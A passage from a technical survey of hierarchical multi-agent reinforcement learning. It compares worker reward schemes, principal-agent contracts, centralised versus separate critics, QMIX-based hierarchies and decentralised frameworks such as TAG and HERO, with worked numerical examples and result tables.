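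In such a chain, the second speaker's message depends on what it heard from the first. If each message is corrected separately, the second correction may rely on an out-of-date first message and so be wrong. Ahilan and Dayan therefore start with the first speaker and use each new message to compute the next. Correcting the messages separately gave no clear improvement over plain MADDPG, which learned slowly and performed poorly. Correcting them in order led to much faster learning and a higher score.

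## What should a worker be rewarded for?

FMH rewards its workers for approaching the landmarks that their manager selects, and in one task it also penalises them for colliding. Other designs use different mixtures. A worker's reward can include obedience to the manager, costs that the worker itself runs up, and the task reward. Each mixture has a typical failure:

| Worker's reward | Example | Typical failure |
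|---|---|---|
| Obedience only | The 1992 maze learner, HIRO | The worker carries out bad orders |
| Obedience minus its own costs | FMH with collisions | The worker avoids costly orders |
| Obedience plus task reward | FuN | The worker disobeys when the task reward weighs too much |
| Task reward only | Option-critic | The worker ignores orders |

Under reward hiding, a robot that gets a reward of 1 for going to bin A when ordered will go there even if the bin is empty. The order covers only the destination, so the robot isn't penalized for bumping into its teammate on the way.

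Subtracting the worker's own penalties, such as those for collisions, from its reward gives it a reason to avoid them, but the designer then has to decide how large they should be. If reaching the bin earns 1, each collision subtracts 1, and the route brings more than one collision on average, the robot earns more by staying at the depot.

Adding the task reward lets a worker disobey a bad order. If obeying an order to go elsewhere earns 1 and the robot has learned that a trip to bin B brings a task reward of 3, it will go to B once the task reward is weighted above a third. The team gains if the robot is right, but the manager can no longer rely on its orders being followed. If the team shares one task reward, the worker's reward also depends partly on what its teammates do again. FuN did best with a mixture of this kind, but it controls a single agent, so it has no teammates that could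 affect its reward.

If a worker receives only the task reward, the manager's order is one more input, which the worker will use only if it contains information the worker lacks. The worker also has to wait for the task reward, as a flat learner does.

### Paying workers the manager's advantage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, avoid having to choose a weight. Their system controls one simulated robot. Every k steps its manager picks one of six skills, and at each of those steps the worker receives

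r = ( R + γV(s′) − V(s) ) / k

Here R is the task reward collected over the k steps, V is the manager's value function, and s and s′ are the states before and after them. The part in brackets is the manager's advantage, or how much better the outcome was than its critic's estimate.

Ignoring discounting, the bracketed terms over a whole episode add up to the total task reward minus the value of the starting state. The intermediate values cancel because the value at the end of one order is also the value at the start of the next. The worker cannot change where it starts, so it can raise its total only by raising the task reward.

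The worker therefore has the same aim as one that receives only the task reward, but its rewards arrive earlier. Once the manager's critic has learned that a doorway leads to the goal, the worker is rewarded for reaching it. Li and colleagues note that this resembles potential-based reward shaping, an older technique in which a designer assigns values to states by hand.

They prove that improving the worker's own reward also improves the joint policy if each level's algorithm reliably improves its own objective, the other level stays fixed meanwhile, and the discount factors are close to 1. In practice, they trained both levels on the same data, which was about twice as fast as alternating between them and reached the same success rate.

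The cancellation works even if the critic's values are wrong, but then the worker gets its rewards at the wrong moments. Li and colleagues therefore trained the six skills in advance, so that the manager had something useful to evaluate from the start. In three tasks with a simulated ant or swimmer, their system learned faster and reached higher scores than a method that kept the same skills frozen. This result supports letting the worker adapt, but it doesn't show whether the advantage is a better reward than others that would also let the worker adapt.

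This reward does not depend on whether the worker obeys the manager, so the six skills could collapse into one, as learned options often do. To guard against this, the worker is shown only its own joint angles, so the manager's choice of skill is its only source of information about the walls and the goal.

### HiMPo passes the advantage down three levels

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *HAVEN*, extended advantage-based rewards to teams, but computed them from the whole team's reward. Marzi, Alippi and Cini's *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents HiMPo, which gives each worker a signal based on its own results.

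HiMPo has a manager, several sub-managers and a group of workers under each sub-manager. Only the workers are agents in the environment. The levels above them are extra parts of the network, which works as follows:

1. Each worker converts its observation into a list of numbers. It then exchanges messages with its neighbours and updates its list.
2. Each sub-manager combines the lists of its workers and exchanges messages with the other sub-managers. The manager combines the sub-managers' lists.
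3. The manager sends every sub-manager a subgoal, which is a learned vector. It does this once every K × α steps.
4. Every α steps, each sub-manager sends a subgoal to each of its workers.
5. At every step, each worker chooses an action based on its subgoal and its lists from before and after the exchange of messages.

All the workers share one policy, and all the sub-managers share another. The rewards for the three levels are:

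- Manager, for a subgoal sent to sub-manager s: the task reward that each worker in the group collects over K × α steps, averaged over the group.
- Sub-manager, for a subgoal sent to worker w: A(manager) / K + the task reward that w collects over α steps.
- Worker, at each step: A(sub-manager) / α.

A is the advantage, calculated as before but from each level's own reward. The sub-manager has a second term because the first is the same for every worker in the group and therefore cannot distinguish a good order from a bad one sent at the same moment.

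For example, suppose a group has two robots, with K = 2, α = 5 and no discounting. Robot 1 collects 4 in the first five steps and 2 in the next five, while robot 2 collects 1 in each period. The totals are 6 and 2, so the manager's reward is 4. If its critic's value estimate is 10 before the ten steps and 9 after them, the manager's advantage is 4 + 9 − 10 = 3.

Half of this, 1.5, goes to each order that the sub-manager sent. Suppose the sub-manager's critic put the value for either robot at 12 at the start and 8.5 after five steps. The rewards for the first five steps are then:

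| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the manager's advantage | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Own task reward | 4 | 1 |
| Sub-manager's reward | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Sub-manager's advantage | 5.5 + 8.5 − 12 = 2 | 2.5 + 8.5 − 12 = −1 |
| Worker's reward at each step | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Robot 2 receives a negative reward, even though it collected something and its group did better than expected, because the sub-manager's critic had predicted that the robot would do better.

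This version assumes a fixed hierarchy. When robots can move between groups, a robot may have a new sub-manager by the time HiMPo uses the later value, and it is unclear whose estimate to use. Marzi and colleagues use the new sub-manager's estimate, but only for a limited number of steps. Omitting the estimates lowered the scores. Using them for too many steps also hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to harder credit assignment.

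### What the alignment theorems guarantee

Marzi and colleagues prove a theorem for each level: a policy that maximises the level's own reward also maximises the agents' task reward. The proofs rely on values cancelling from one order to the next, and they assume that

- the other levels stay fixed while one level learns;
- for sub-managers and workers, the discount factors are close to 1, and K and α are not too large;
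- the agents are interchangeable, with the same kinds of observations, actions and rewards;
- each agent's place in the hierarchy stays as it was at the start of the episode.

In the experiments, all levels learned at the same time with a discount factor of 0.99, and the groups kept changing in one of the two main tasks.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems show only that the scheme does not give workers rewards that conflict with the task. The plain task reward also meets this standard, and experiments are needed to determine whether HiMPo's rewards are easier to learn from.

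### Withholding the task reward helps in one task

The first task is a foraging game for ten agents on a grid. An agent that eats food receives an individual reward. If it carries the food to a fixed landmark instead, it gets no reward, but the episode lasts longer and everyone has more time to eat. Delivering an item of value 4 adds 40 steps to an episode that would otherwise end after 100. Harder versions have larger grids and sparser food. For this task, HiMPo used only two levels, with every worker directly under the manager, and workers received a new subgoal every five steps.

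In the second task, robots explore an area and earn reward for each cell that no robot has visited, with more for cells near three hidden peaks. HiMPo used all three levels here, including one sub-manager for each quarter of the area.

The researchers compared HiMPo's rewards with three alternatives. The table gives the average return and the standard deviation over eight runs for foraging and six for exploration:

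| Worker's reward | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMPo | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 | 66 ± 4 | 102 ± 9 | 121 ± 16 |
| HiMPo plus task reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 | 68 ± 4 | 91 ± 9 | 117 ± 12 |
| Task reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 | 73 ± 4 | 103 ± 7 | 117 ± 14 |
| HiMPo without the sub-managers' local term | – | – | – | 33 ± 6 | 52 ± 4 | 67 ± 7 |

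On the hard foraging task, HiMPo scored about three times as high as either variant that gave workers the task reward directly. Those variants' small spreads suggest that all their runs converged on eating. On the medium task, the large spread for the mixed reward suggests that only some runs learned to deliver. The mixed reward had the highest average on the easy task, though the spreads overlap.

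The theorems cannot explain this gap, since adding the task reward to a signal that already directs the worker towards it should not change which policy is best. Part of the explanation may be that the manager looks further ahead than the worker. The discount factor is 0.99 per decision, and the manager decides only once every five steps, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 82 per cent of an immediate one to the manager but only 37 per cent to a worker. The reward for delivering food comes late, so the manager's values may simply give the worker a longer horizon. A flat learner with a discount factor of about 0.998 would look as far ahead as the manager and would be a useful comparison.

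The exploration results give little reason to withhold the task reward. With seven robots, the difference between 121 and 117 is well within the spread, and with three robots the plain task reward had the highest average. Robots in this task earn a reward as soon as they enter a new cell, so they do not have to give up an immediate reward for a later one. The sub-managers' local term did matter, since scores fell by about half without it.

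These experiments change the rewards and the hierarchy, but none removes the subgoals while keeping the rewards, so it is unclear how much the workers rely on the subgoals. HiMPo's rewards also work best when each agent has its own task reward. If the team shares one, as in the StarCraft battles that Marzi and colleagues also tried, all subgoals sent at the same step lead to the same return, and the manager has to infer each worker's contribution indirectly.

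### The shape of the hierarchy matters too

In the exploration task, a robot normally changes sub-manager when it crosses into another quarter. The researchers also tried fixing the groups at the start of each episode, and removing the sub-managers altogether:

| Hierarchy | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels, changing groups | 66 ± 4 | 102 ± 9 | 121 ± 16 |
| Three levels, fixed groups | 51 ± 8 | 80 ± 9 | 82 ± 9 |
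| Two levels | 59 ± 9 | 78 ± 14 | 96 ± 7 |

Adding sub-managers helped only when the groups changed with the robots' positions. With fixed groups, a sub-manager may soon be directing robots scattered over the whole area, and adding sub-managers brought no improvement. The designer also helped the successful version by dividing the area into quarters.

### When workers have aims of their own

So far, managers have given up nothing to reward their workers. A designer who controls the workers' training can give them any reward, because it is only a number in a learning rule. The designer can't do this if the workers belong to someone else or already have preferences. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A *principal* wants something done, an *agent* puts in the effort to do it, and the two want different things. The principal usually offers a contract that ties payments to results.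 Ahilan and Dayan also describe their manager's job as a principal-agent problem, but their manager gives up nothing to make its workers obey.

In the standard version, the principal sees the outcome but not the agent's action, and payments cannot be negative, a rule known as limited liability. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example whose numbers fit a simple story. An agent can work, at a cost of 0.8, or idle for free. Working succeeds 90 per cent of the time and idling 10 per cent. A success is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal, which pays only for successes:

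| Payment for success | Agent's gain from working | Agent's gain from idling | Agent's choice | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0 | Idle | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | Idle | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Work | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | Work | 0.32 |

(By convention, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour.)

A payment of 0.9 covers the cost of working, but the agent still prefers to idle because idling sometimes succeeds by luck. The best payment is 1, which leaves the agent 0.1 ahead on average. The principal loses that 0.1 because it cannot see the agent's action.

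The table also shows why learning a contract is risky: if the principal underestimates the best payment by a tenth, it loses most of its gain. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) say that optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle for reasons like this, and turn to simpler ones. A linear contract, for instance, gives the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward. In this example, a share of about 64 per cent gives the same payment of 1.

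### M³RL learns whom to pay for what

In *M³RL*, Shu and Tian (2018) trained a manager that offers self-interested workers a bonus for reaching an assigned goal. A worker that reaches a goal receives the value it privately places on that goal, plus the bonus if the goal was the assigned one. The manager receives its own value for the goal, minus the bonus, only if the worker reaches the assigned goal.

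In the resource-collection task, a worker values its favourite of four resources at 1 and the others at 0. Each resource collected under contract is worth 3 to the manager, which can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A bonus of 1 is enough for a worker to collect its favourite, leaving the manager a profit of 2. For any other resource, a bonus of 1 only equals what the worker would get from collecting its favourite without a bonus. A bonus of 2 makes the other resource the better choice for the worker and leaves the manager a profit of 1.

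The workers choose the goal with the highest payoff without checking whether they have the skill to reach it, so a worker may sign a contract for a resource that it cannot dig up. The manager then pays nothing, but it has wasted the worker's time.

The manager learns about its workers in two ways. It records how often each worker finished each goal, at each bonus, within a given time. It also uses a network that tracks the worker's behaviour during the episode and learns to predict its next action. To explore, the manager sometimes gives a worker one random goal for the whole episode, so that failure reflects the worker's skill or willingness and not just a lack of time. FMH repeats messages for a similar reason.

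In a second task, workers make items in stages, and the manager receives a reward of 10 for a finished item but nothing for materials or parts. Because it has to pay workers long before it receives any reward, a manager early in training could easily learn to pay nobody. Shu and Tian therefore gave it "loans" by leaving the cost of bonuses out of the learning rule for the first part of training.

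The manager trained with a population of 40 workers, with four or eight present at a time. It earned rewards comparable to those of a manager that knew every worker's true skills and preferences. It also adapted quickly when the researchers replaced three-quarters of the team every 2,000 episodes. A version that explored by occasionally changing goals at random did about as well with a stable team, but never reached a comparable reward when the team kept changing.

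Most of these workers followed fixed rules. When Shu and Tian used workers trained by reinforcement learning instead, the manager learned more slowly but eventually did about as well. But these workers had been trained beforehand and chose among the offers they received, so they could not learn, for example, that refusing a low bonus might bring a higher one.

### Contracts over many steps

Ivanov and colleagues let both the principal and the agent plan ahead. At each step, the principal offers a contract, the agent chooses an action, and the outcome affects the next state. The method alternates between finding the agent's best behaviour given the principal's contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given how the agent responds. In a game of T steps, this reaches an equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The equilibrium is *subgame-perfect*, meaning neither side relies on threats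 it would not want to carry out.

In larger problems, deep Q-learning replaces the exact solutions. The principal learns which action to induce from the agent at each step, then calculates the smallest payments that make this action the agent's best choice. The calculation requires access to the agent's value estimates during training. In randomly generated decision trees, the resulting contracts came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best possible result for the principal.

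The multi-agent test uses the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Selfish players collect both colours, even though a blue player that takes a red coin gains only 0.2 and deprives the red player of a possible 1. The principal tries to maximise the players' total reward while paying as little as possible.

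Its payments make the recommended action best for each player whatever the other does. In FMH's small coordination game, the same was true for the player that received a goal. The principal making these payments sees everyone's actions, unlike the principal in the standard problem.

After training the principal, Ivanov and colleagues tested it on new players that learned from scratch. Together the players did about as well as fully cooperative ones, and followed the recommendations in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of states. The payments came to just over 30 per cent of the players' total reward. Spending the same budget on increasing all rewards by a constant proportion worked much less well, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. This is good evidence that it matters in which states the principal pays, as well as how much. On a smaller grid, however, the method needed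 small extra payments to keep the players from deviating.

Later work fills some of the gaps. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal learns linear contracts for several agents of different types. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) covers several agents whose actions the principal cannot see, a case for which its authors knew of no earlier practical algorithm. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses which of two language models to use on mathematics problems and how much effort to spend. A principal that tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes settled on one close to the share that theory predicted.

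The agent in that last experiment was frozen while the principal learned. An agent that keeps learning could be harder to deal with. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes recent research on agents that manipulate a learning principal by misreporting or by arranging misleading observations. A worker might idle when offered fair pay until the manager learns to offer more. M³RL's workers could not do this because they were fixed, and the Coin Game players could not gain from it because the principal had finished learning before they started.

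## How much do these hierarchies depend on centralised training?

FMH trains its agents separately, yet with ten listeners it did far better than MADDPG, whose critics see every agent during training. This might suggest that a team with a manager can do without centralised training. But "centralised" can refer to at least five things that a team may share:

- a critic or value function that sees all the agents, used only during training;
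- one task reward for the whole team;
- parameters, so that several agents run copies of one network and learn from each other's experience;
- timing, so that all agents choose new subgoals at the same moment;
- observations, which a manager gathers from everyone while the team acts.

The team must maintain shared timing and shared observations for as long as it operates, but it needs the other forms of centralisation only during training.

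### What a centralised critic can and cannot fix

Researchers long assumed that a critic that sees everyone helps agents to cooperate. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a small game to show why it may not. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the table:

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
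|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. If each has its own critic, agent 1 learns that A is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, and that C is worth about 3.7. It therefore moves towards C. Agent 2 does the same, and once both favour C, neither has a reason to try A.

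A centralised critic learns all nine payoffs correctly, including the 11, but agent 1 cannot choose agent 2's action. When agent 1 plays A, the critic's feedback is 11, −30 or 0, depending on agent 2's action, and the average is again −6.3. In 50 runs of each method, both kinds of team settled on C and a payoff of 5. A single learner that picked both actions always found the payoff of 11.

Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, once the critics have converged, a centralised critic and the agents' own critics push the policies in the same direction on average, and the centralised critic's feedback varies at least as much. In the game, an agent's own critic always gives A a value of −6.3, while the centralised critic's values for A range from −30 to 11.

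The centralised critic is easier to train because it doesn't have to average over teammates whose behaviour keeps changing, so its estimates are less out of date. In most of the tasks Lyu and colleagues tried, including StarCraft battles, centralised and separate critics did about equally well. Separate critics were more reliable in several navigation tasks, and did better in a task about catching a moving target when the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12 squares.

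Many centralised critics estimate value from the true state of the environment. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove that such a critic can push policies in the wrong direction when agents see only part of the situation. For example, suppose two agents must listen before choosing between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so a critic that uses only the state gives the same value before and after it. The critic therefore accounts for the penalty for listening but not the benefit. The researchers recommend giving the critic the agents' histories as well as the state. They also report few clear differences between critics on most popular benchmarks, partly because agents in those benchmarks can already see most of what matters.

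This may help to explain an earlier result. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained teams with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each agent had only a local value function. With little tuning, these teams matched or outperformed the leading methods that used joint value functions.

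### How QMIX combines separate values

The theorem about critics applies to methods in which a critic trains separate policies. Several hierarchies instead use QMIX, in which each agent learns Q-values for its own actions. During training, a *mixing network* combines the values of the chosen actions into one estimate for the team, Q(team). The system trains this estimate on the team's reward, and the corrections pass back through the mixing network to each agent.

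*QMIX* (2018) places the method between independent Q-learning and a single learner for the whole team. The mixing network must be monotonic, which means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's:

∂Q(team) / ∂Q(i) ≥ 0 for every agent i

To guarantee this, QMIX keeps the mixing network's weights non-negative. Separate small networks compute these weights from the full state, so the mixture can change with the situation. An older method, VDN (value decomposition networks), just adds the agents' values, as *Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains.

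Suppose that in some state the mixture is 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂. Robot 1 values bin A at 3 and bin B at 1, while robot 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. The team's estimates are then:

| | Robot 2 to A | Robot 2 to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 to A** | 6.5 | 7 |
| **Robot 1 to B** | 2.5 | 3 |

The highest estimate, 7, is for the pair of actions the robots would choose on their own. After training, the robots no longer need the mixing network, because each can pick its own best action.

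Monotonic mixing also does not fit some problems, as Amato points out. The two robots in the corridor are an example. Robot 1 should go to whichever bin robot 2 does not, so it must give A the higher value when robot 2 goes to B, and B the higher value when robot 2 goes to A. It has only one value for each bin, so it cannot do both. QMIX may still settle on one of the two good plans, but some of its other estimates will be wrong.

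*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests viewing the mixing network as "a manager that coordinates learning". Unlike a feudal manager, the network is used only during training and sends the agents no instructions.

### One hierarchy trained in three ways

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Tang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction*. Their team has no overall manager. Each agent has its own manager, which picks a subgoal from the designer's list, and its own worker, which receives an intrinsic reward for reaching it. The workers learn independently in every version. Only the managers' training differs:

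- In h-IL (hierarchical independent learner), each manager learns alone by Q-learning.
- In h-Comm, each manager's network also receives the average of the other managers' internal values. They continue to exchange these values after training.
- In h-Qmix, a mixing network combines the managers' values during training.

The first test was an extended version of the trash-collection task, with two agents in three grid worlds. In two of them, the agents earned 0.5 for each can they put in a bin. In the third, they earned 1 if both used the upper bin, 0.5 if both used the lower one and 0.1 if they used different bins. The subgoals were picking up, putting down, and moving to a particular can or bin, with up to 15 steps for each move.

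Flat independent learners earned almost no reward in any of the three worlds, even with better exploration and replay. The h-IL agents learned all three tasks and came close to the best possible score in two, including the one with the shared bin. Tang and colleagues therefore did not report results for h-Comm and h-Qmix here. In these small worlds, agents with well-chosen subgoals could learn to coordinate without a centralised value function.

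In the second, harder test, three defenders in the mobile game *Fever Basketball* had up to 20 seconds to stop a strong built-in team from scoring, and they received a single reward of 1 or −1 at the end. Each manager chose one of the three opponents and told its worker either to run to that player or to guard closely. The workers trained first, for 200,000 updates, while the managers gave random orders.

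Tang and colleagues also changed how the managers learn from stored experience, using a method called augmented concurrent experience replay (ACER). An order that lasts 15 steps normally produces one record, from its start to its end. ACER adds a record from each step in between to the end, which makes 15 in all. It also draws records from the same moments for every agent, so that they all learn from the same situations together.

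The table gives the percentage of shots that the defenders blocked and the percentage that missed. In the last two columns, each defender could choose a new subgoal when it was ready, instead of at the same time as the others.

| Method | Blocked | Missed | Blocked, separate timing | Missed, separate timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat independent learners | 2 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| Trained workers, random managers | 16 | 43 | 16 | 43 |
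| h-IL | 27 | 50 | 24 | 48 |
| h-Comm | 34 | 55 | 30 | 53 |
| h-Qmix | 30 | 55 | – | – |
| h-IL with ACER | 36 | 55 | 31 | 52 |
| h-Comm with ACER | 37 | 58 | 31 | 54 |

Most of the improvement came from the workers. Training the workers while managers acted at random raised the share of missed shots by 18 points. Independent learning by the managers added 7, and communication or mixing added 5 more. Flat versions of QMIX and the communication method did no better than flat independent learners. A mixing network divides credit between agents but doesn't shorten the delay before a reward at the end of the game.

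ACER helped the independent managers about as much as communication or mixing did. However, drawing records from the same moments is a mild form of centralised training under Amato's broad definition, because the agents have to coordinate their learning. The researchers did not test ACER's two parts separately, so the benefit may have come mainly from the extra records.

Letting agents start and end subgoals at different times lowered the scores of the learned hierarchies by 2 to 6 points. It also ruled out basic h-Qmix, whose mixing network needs subgoals that start and end together. If one agent's subgoal lasts from step 0 to step 9 and another agent starts a new one at step 5, Tang and colleagues suggest cutting the longer record at step 5, but they did not test this.

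The basketball test has two limitations. Each manager saw the positions of all the players, so the results don't show what centralised training would add for managers that see only part of the court. The workers also received a hand-designed reward for good defensive positions, and the flat learners did not.

### Two hierarchies that rely on mixing

Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, removed the designer's list. In their system, HSD, each player's manager picks one of four or eight numbered skills every ten steps, at the same time as the other managers. QMIX trains the managers, while the workers learn independently. The workers' intrinsic reward resembles the one in *Diversity Is All You Need*. It is the probability that a second network, given a worker's movements, assigns to the skill the manager picked.

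Yang and colleagues also give the workers the team's reward, so that the skills are useful as well as recognisable. The workers start with only that reward. The weight on the intrinsic reward then rises by 0.01 each time the team wins more than 70 per cent of its evaluation games, up to a limit of 0.4. The players did worse without the team's reward.

The test was a simulated team sport with three players a side, in which every player could see the whole field. The four skills took on different roles, with one used mostly for stealing the ball and another for shooting. Yang and colleagues then replaced some of the trained players with scripted ones. The table gives the percentage of games won and lost, and the rest were draws:

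| Teammates | HSD | Flat QMIX | Flat independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 46 won, 39 lost | 55 won, 23 lost | 36 won, 46 lost |
| One scripted | 49 won, 45 lost | 48 won, 44 lost | 32 won, 54 lost |
| Two scripted | 52 won, 45 lost | 45 won, 51 lost | 37 won, 58 lost |

With familiar teammates, flat QMIX did best, far ahead of the flat independent learners, so centralised training helped here, unlike in the basketball game. Rewards also came more often than in that game, since a team gained or lost 0.1 whenever the ball changed hands.

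HSD coped better than QMIX with unfamiliar teammates. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because HSD's workers learned independently, whereas QMIX players had learned to rely on each other. But the flat independent learners also lost more games when paired with scripted teammates, so independent learning cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment also did not test HSD with independent managers, which would have shown how much the mixing network contributed.

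HAVEN, by Xu and colleagues, uses QMIX for the workers as well. Its managers choose among eight unlabelled options every three steps. The workers receive the team's task reward plus a share of the managers' advantage. Both levels learn at the same time, without pretraining or a designer's list of options.

HAVEN won more often than flat QMIX over five runs of each StarCraft battle, particularly in three of the harder ones. Adding HAVEN also improved both QMIX and VDN in four short football scenarios. HSD did poorly in StarCraft, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its method for discovering skills doesn't work when agents see only part of the battlefield.

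Both parts of the HAVEN workers' reward mattered. Workers did far worse than the full system in one large battle when rewarded only with the advantage, and did poorly in another when given only the task reward. Performance also fell when managers chose less often, so HAVEN's gains probably don't come from looking far ahead. The comparison with HSD doesn't show how much the workers' extra mixing network helps, because the two methods differ in several other ways. HAVEN also has more networks than flat QMIX, and a larger flat network might have closed some of the gap.

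### Managers that gather observations while the team acts

Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues (2025), in *TAG*, describe their framework as fully decentralised. It can have any number of levels, and each level serves as the environment of the level above. At every step, the agents at one level do the following:

1. They receive a command from above and messages from below.
2. Each agent uses both to choose its own action. For an agent that is not at the bottom, this action is a command to the level below.
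3. The level below repeats the process, until the agents at the bottom act in the real environment.
4. New messages and rewards travel back up, and each agent passes a message and a reward to the level above.

A manager faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and each level can use a different algorithm. The manager's commands are extra inputs to the workers, not subgoals in the feudal sense, because a worker gets no reward for obeying them.

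Paolo and colleagues tested teams of four workers that either spread out to cover an area or kept an object balanced. The two-level teams had one manager for all four workers, while the three-level teams had a top manager over two middle managers with two workers each. They compared these teams with flat independent PPO, a single PPO learner that controlled all four agents, and MAPPO (multi-agent PPO), which uses a centralised critic.

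In the covering task, only three-level teams matched a hand-written rule that sent each agent to its own target. The two-level teams did about as well as MAPPO and independent PPO but learned faster, and the single PPO learner did badly. In the balancing task, the best team had three levels and learned to compress its messages into eight numbers. The same compression hurt performance in the covering task. These results are averages of five runs.

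In most of these teams, each message contained all the observations from the level below, and each reward was the sum of the rewards below. The top manager therefore received all the workers' observations, both during and after training. In some versions, the upper levels also used MAPPO. TAG has no central learner for the whole team, but its managers still need everyone's observations.

The single PPO learner also had everyone's observations, so access to them was not enough. The number of options each manager has to choose from may matter more. If each subordinate receives one of five commands, a manager with four subordinates chooses from 5⁴ = 625 combinations, while a manager with two chooses from 25. This could explain much of the advantage of three levels.

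To check that the workers used their commands, Paolo and colleagues compared commands with actions during training. A worker's actions correlated with its own commands but not with those sent to other workers. This is limited evidence that workers used the commands, because the manager saw the worker's observations. Both could have been reacting to the same situation even if the worker ignored every command.

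HiMPo also gathers information from all its workers while they act. On its hard foraging task, Marzi and colleagues found that flat PPO teams learned only to eat, with or without a centralised critic.

An agent can also try to predict its teammates. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Opponent Modeling for Distributed Multi-agent Cooperation* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to cars that change lanes, in a system called HERO. Each car has its own critic and a manager that chooses between keeping its lane, slowing down, accelerating and changing lane. Each car learns to predict the others' next choices from their past ones, and can make a new choice as soon as its own manoeuvre ends.

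In 20 runs with small real vehicles, the HERO team changed lanes successfully in 80 per cent of runs and collided in 20 per cent. COMA, a flat method with a centralised critic, succeeded in 65 per cent and collided in 35 per cent. The result shows that a hierarchy can work on real vehicles without a centralised critic or shared timing. It does not show that separate critics were better, because HERO's cars had practised driving and changing lanes alone beforehand.

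### What the manager takes over

The following table compares the systems. "Upper" and "lower" refer to the managers' and workers' levels.

| System | Centralised value function in training | Team reward | Shared parameters | Shared timing | Gathers observations while acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMH | No | Manager only | Identical workers | Yes | No |
| h-IL | No | Upper | Lower, sometimes both | Optional | No |
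| h-Comm | No | Upper | Lower | Optional | Yes, as internal values |
| h-Qmix | Upper | Upper | Lower | Yes | No |
| HSD | Upper | Both | Both | Yes | No |
| HAVEN | Both | Both | Both | Yes | No |
| TAG, all-PPO version | No | Summed for upper levels | No | Yes | Yes |
| HiMPo | No | Averaged by group for the manager | Within each level | Yes | Yes |
| HERO | No | Upper, in part | Lower | No | No, but cars see past choices |

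The centralised component that hierarchies most often avoid is a critic for the workers. Lyu and colleagues expect such a critic to add little when agents' decisions rarely depend on what the others do. A good subgoal creates that situation. For example, a defender that has to guard one opponent can mostly ignore its teammates. Workers can no longer ignore each other if they get in each other's way or if their reward includes the team's result, which may be why HAVEN uses mixing at both levels.

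Shared parameters and shared timing are much more common, even in systems that their designers call decentralised. Sharing parameters is easy when agents are alike, but it still requires collecting their experience in one place during training.

A manager that sets subgoals for the whole team makes the difficult joint decision itself. In the game with the payoff of 11, separate policies failed even with a perfect centralised critic, but a learner that chose both actions succeeded. The manager likewise chooses for all the workers together. It chooses less often and from fewer options for each worker, but the number of possible subgoal combinations still grows exponentially with the number of workers. It must also be able to communicate with the workers while they act.

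In h-Qmix, HSD and HAVEN, each agent has its own manager, so the agents don't need to exchange messages after training. These methods suit robots that can train together in a simulator but may lose contact later. FMH and the all-PPO version of TAG suit robots that can communicate reliably but have no simulator in which to train a joint value function.

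## Does it matter whether actions are discrete or continuous?

The choice of algorithm depends partly on whether the options are *discrete*, like "bin A" and "bin B", or *continuous*, like a position or a force. QMIX gives a value to every option, so the managers in h-Qmix, HSD and HAVEN choose from discrete lists. DDPG, the algorithm behind FMH, improves an action by adjusting it a little at a time, which only makes sense if the action is a number.

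A hierarchy's designer has to settle this twice. The subgoal space contains everything a manager can order, and the action space contains everything a worker can do. Either can be discrete or continuous, whatever the other is. For example, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, put a manager that picks named skills above drones that control the thrust of each rotor. The table gives an example of each combination:

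| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
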